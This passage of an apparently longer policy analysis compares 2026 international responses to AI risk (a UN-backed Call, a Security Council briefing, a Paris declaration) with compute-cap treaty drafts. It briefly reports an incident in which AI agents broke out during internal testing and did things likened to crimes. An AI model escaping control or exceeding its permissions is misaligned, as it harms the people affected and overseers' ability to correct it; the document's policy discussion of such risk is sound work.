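The Call is less than a page long and makes three requests. It asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they release a model and enough access for independent evaluators. It asks governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region evaluate AI. It asks UN members to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when an AI system crosses a capability threshold.

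None of this obliges a government to act. The word "mandatory" appears in the request to companies, which cannot make a test mandatory for their competitors, and the signers did not promise to pass laws that would do so. The Call doesn't mention training compute, chips, a pause or any of the drafts. By the grades set out above, it only resembles the drafts.

The last request is most like the treaties. In it, the signers imagine an international body, verification and thresholds, which the treaties also have.

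| | The Call | 2023 treaty draft | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International body | An institution that UN members would explore creating | An agency that governments would negotiate later | A council led by the United States and China, with a technical body under it |
| What the thresholds measure | Capabilities, not yet specified | Training compute | Training compute and the size of chip clusters |
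| What happens when someone crosses one | The institution convenes governments | A ban applies, and suspected cases go to the Security Council | A ban applies, backed by sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| Main safety check | Before a company releases a model | During training, so that the state can stop a run at the limit | Before and during training |

The bottom row matters most because the testing that the Call asks for would happen at about the same stage as the internal test in which OpenAI's agents broke out, so it could expose a dangerous model only after it had been built. A cap on training compute would apply earlier, and in that respect the drafters have a better answer to the incident than the governments reacting to it.

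The Call's capability thresholds have the same weakness, because the institution would convene governments to discuss a model that already exists. The governments might learn something useful, but a company that had just spent billions of dollars on the model would take part in the discussion or lobby them from outside.

The signers could have gone further without waiting for the great powers. The 2023 treaty draft takes effect after two ratifications, so Norway and Finland could have brought it into force between themselves. They would then have had to forbid their own citizens to use any model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which by 2026 included nearly every popular chatbot, while American and Chinese developers remained unbound. The signers therefore had good reason to ask for an institution instead.

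The Netherlands has some leverage because it is home to the chip-equipment maker ASML, as does the European Commission because it represents one of the world's largest markets. Aguirre wanted countries to use this kind of leverage. He called for mandatory licenses both to develop and to release AI systems, criminal liability for executives, a halt to recursive self-improvement, and the exclusion of noncompliant companies from the market. A group of countries could exclude such companies without American consent, but they would lose access to the best models and probably face a trade dispute.

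Brakel welcomed the Call as the first recognition by heads of state that companies cannot manage the risks alone. He is right that the tone changed, although the Bletchley declaration had already committed governments to work on the same risks. He asked countries to invest in hardware that could verify a future agreement including both the United States and China. This is the part of MIRI's plan that most needs money and that middle powers could most easily pay for. He also warned against protecting companies from liability in exchange for their accepting inspectors.

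### A call for "responsible pacing"

On September 22 UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave his last address to the General Assembly before leaving office at the end of the year. He asked leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI," as Slodkowski (2026) reports in *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars in his last assembly address* for Reuters. He also wanted the countries that lead in AI to share information about safety risks, cooperate on testing, and work toward a common framework for managing them, under independent oversight.

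The request is weaker than the headlines about it suggested, because advancing the conditions for pacing means preparing for a slowdown, not beginning one. A government could prepare by funding research on verification. The request is close to what the AI companies' employees had asked for in July.

His choice of word also suggests where he got it. The treaty drafters write about caps, moratoriums and halts. "Pacing" was the term in the employees' letter, and Amodei had used it in the title of his essay ten days before Guterres spoke. This is not proof, since Guterres could have arrived at such an ordinary word independently. But if any text influenced his speech that September, it more likely came from the companies than from MIRI. Neither Reuters nor the Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted him mentioning a treaty draft or a limit on compute.

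Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, had gone further, according to Brakel. He had urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe. This request is closer to MIRI's restrictions on research than anything in the Call is. It is closer still to the AI Futures Project's proposals for slowing automated research and to Anthropic's warnings since June, so the request alone doesn't show which of them, if any, Türk's office had read.

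The national leaders who spoke about AI that day raised other concerns. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron said every region should have its own computing power and language models, and that France intends to take part in the race to build frontier AI. He also wanted governments to be able to audit the models they depend on. Brazil's Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva attacked a few technology companies for running a race without ethical limits and bypassing the UN. South Korea's Lee Jae Myung feared that the benefits would go to too few countries, and offered to host a global center for AI.

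These are serious obstacles to a cap, and they differ from Trump's flat rejection of global control in the same debate. Macron wants more countries to train large models, while under MIRI's agreement nobody could train a new one. Lula and Lee object that a small group of rich companies and countries dominates AI, and a freeze would leave that group with the best models for as long as it lasted. To win them over, a treaty would need a much firmer promise to share benefits than the one in the 2023 draft, and at least one early reader of that draft thought its promise already went too far.

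### The Security Council briefing

France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, called a meeting on AI for September 23. It was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc (*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Bengio spoke, along with Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face.

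Both the 2023 draft and MIRI's agreement would have states take suspected violations to the Council, so the meeting gave some idea of how the Council would respond.

Bengio made the strongest case for restraint. He told the ambassadors that the agents had done things that would be crimes if a person had done them. He rejected the companies' claim that competition forced them to keep going, arguing that they could choose to slow down. He also called for the licensing of frontier AI, which went further than the panel he co-chairs is allowed to go in its reports.

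Bengio's remarks were the closest that anyone at the meeting is reported to have come to one of the drafts, since licensing is the central idea of ControlAI's brief for governments. They do not count as adoption, because Bengio was speaking as a scientist and not for a government, and Altman, who was also at the meeting, had proposed licensing before ControlAI published anything on the subject.

The executives asked for less, and their requests match the easier levels on Amodei's scale of international agreements. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted countries to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman said that companies in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and recalled that rival countries had cooperated over powerful technologies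 before, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, responded that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He promoted open-source models and warned against small groups of countries that force others to take sides. He did not reject safety rules in the remarks AsiaOne reported, but his support for open models, like Xi's, is hard to reconcile with MIRI's agreement.

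The United States and China can each veto any resolution of the UN Security Council. If a treaty relied on the Council for enforcement, as the 2023 draft largely does, either country could block action against a violator. MIRI's draft avoids some of this problem because members could act without the Council, but it gives the same two countries a veto in the body it would create.

Britain and France were more encouraging. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives that preventing disaster could not be left to them. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the situation to the beginning of the atomic age and said governments now had to regulate AI as they had the atom. All three drafts make the same comparison, but so does nearly everyone who has written about the subject. Barrot spoke one day after the French president had promised to compete at the frontier,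 and neither France nor Britain had signed the Call.

### From New York to Paris

The Call soon had an official successor, a declaration that six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups signed in Paris on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada published it as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Five of the governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands) had supported the Call, and France joined them in signing the declaration. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere.

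The declaration lists earlier efforts it built on, including the Seoul commitments, the September meeting of the Security Council and, by name, the Call. Citation is the strongest grade of evidence for influence, and the Call received it within seven weeks. None of the treaty drafts is on the list, although the oldest was three years old by then. This is not surprising, since governments would rather quote other governments.

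The signers also went a little further than the Call. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and specifically mentioned misaligned models and loss of control. They agreed to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and to set up a shared public collection that could include testing methods. Companies would follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognized, and competent outsiders would check the models.

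If these signers keep their promises, officials will get used to comparing test results across borders, and evaluators will get used to having access. Both would help the inspectors in MIRI's agreement. But the signers described their common ground as clear regulation, quick progress on transparency, incident reports and risk management, and rigorous evaluation standards. These measures govern how companies behave while they build more powerful models. Cohere and Anthropic could therefore sign comfortably, and their signatures are reasonable evidence that the document would not stop anyone from training.

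Guterres returned to the subject on November 24, at a Security Council debate on technology and conflict. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he asked countries to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. He compared AI companies to the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, whom governments hold to account.

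In the same speech he called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but for frontier AI he still proposed a framework for managing risk. He is evidently willing to call for a treaty when he wants one. Campaigners have spent more than a decade building support for a treaty on autonomous weapons, while the compute treaties have had three years and a much smaller campaign.

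The near miss of 2026 moved governments, but not toward the drafts. Within about four months of learning of the intrusion, they had made a joint call, held a Security Council meeting and joined several leading developers in a declaration. At each step they agreed on testing, reporting and common standards, which most of them could accept without giving anything up. MIRI never expected governments to agree to a halt right away, and its suggested path also begins with transparency. But the two governments that matter most stayed out of both the Call and the Paris declaration, so the countries taking the first steps are mostly not the ones that would have to take the later ones.

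Britain may be the next to try. It takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and both the United States and China are members. Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would make control of AI central to the agenda and seek a single set of global standards, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he wants to broker a global agreement. His officials will need a text to start from, and ControlAI already knows many members of the British Parliament. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country can speak, meets in New York in May. Any government that liked one of the drafts could present it there, as Costa Rica once presented a draft for the nuclear campaigners.
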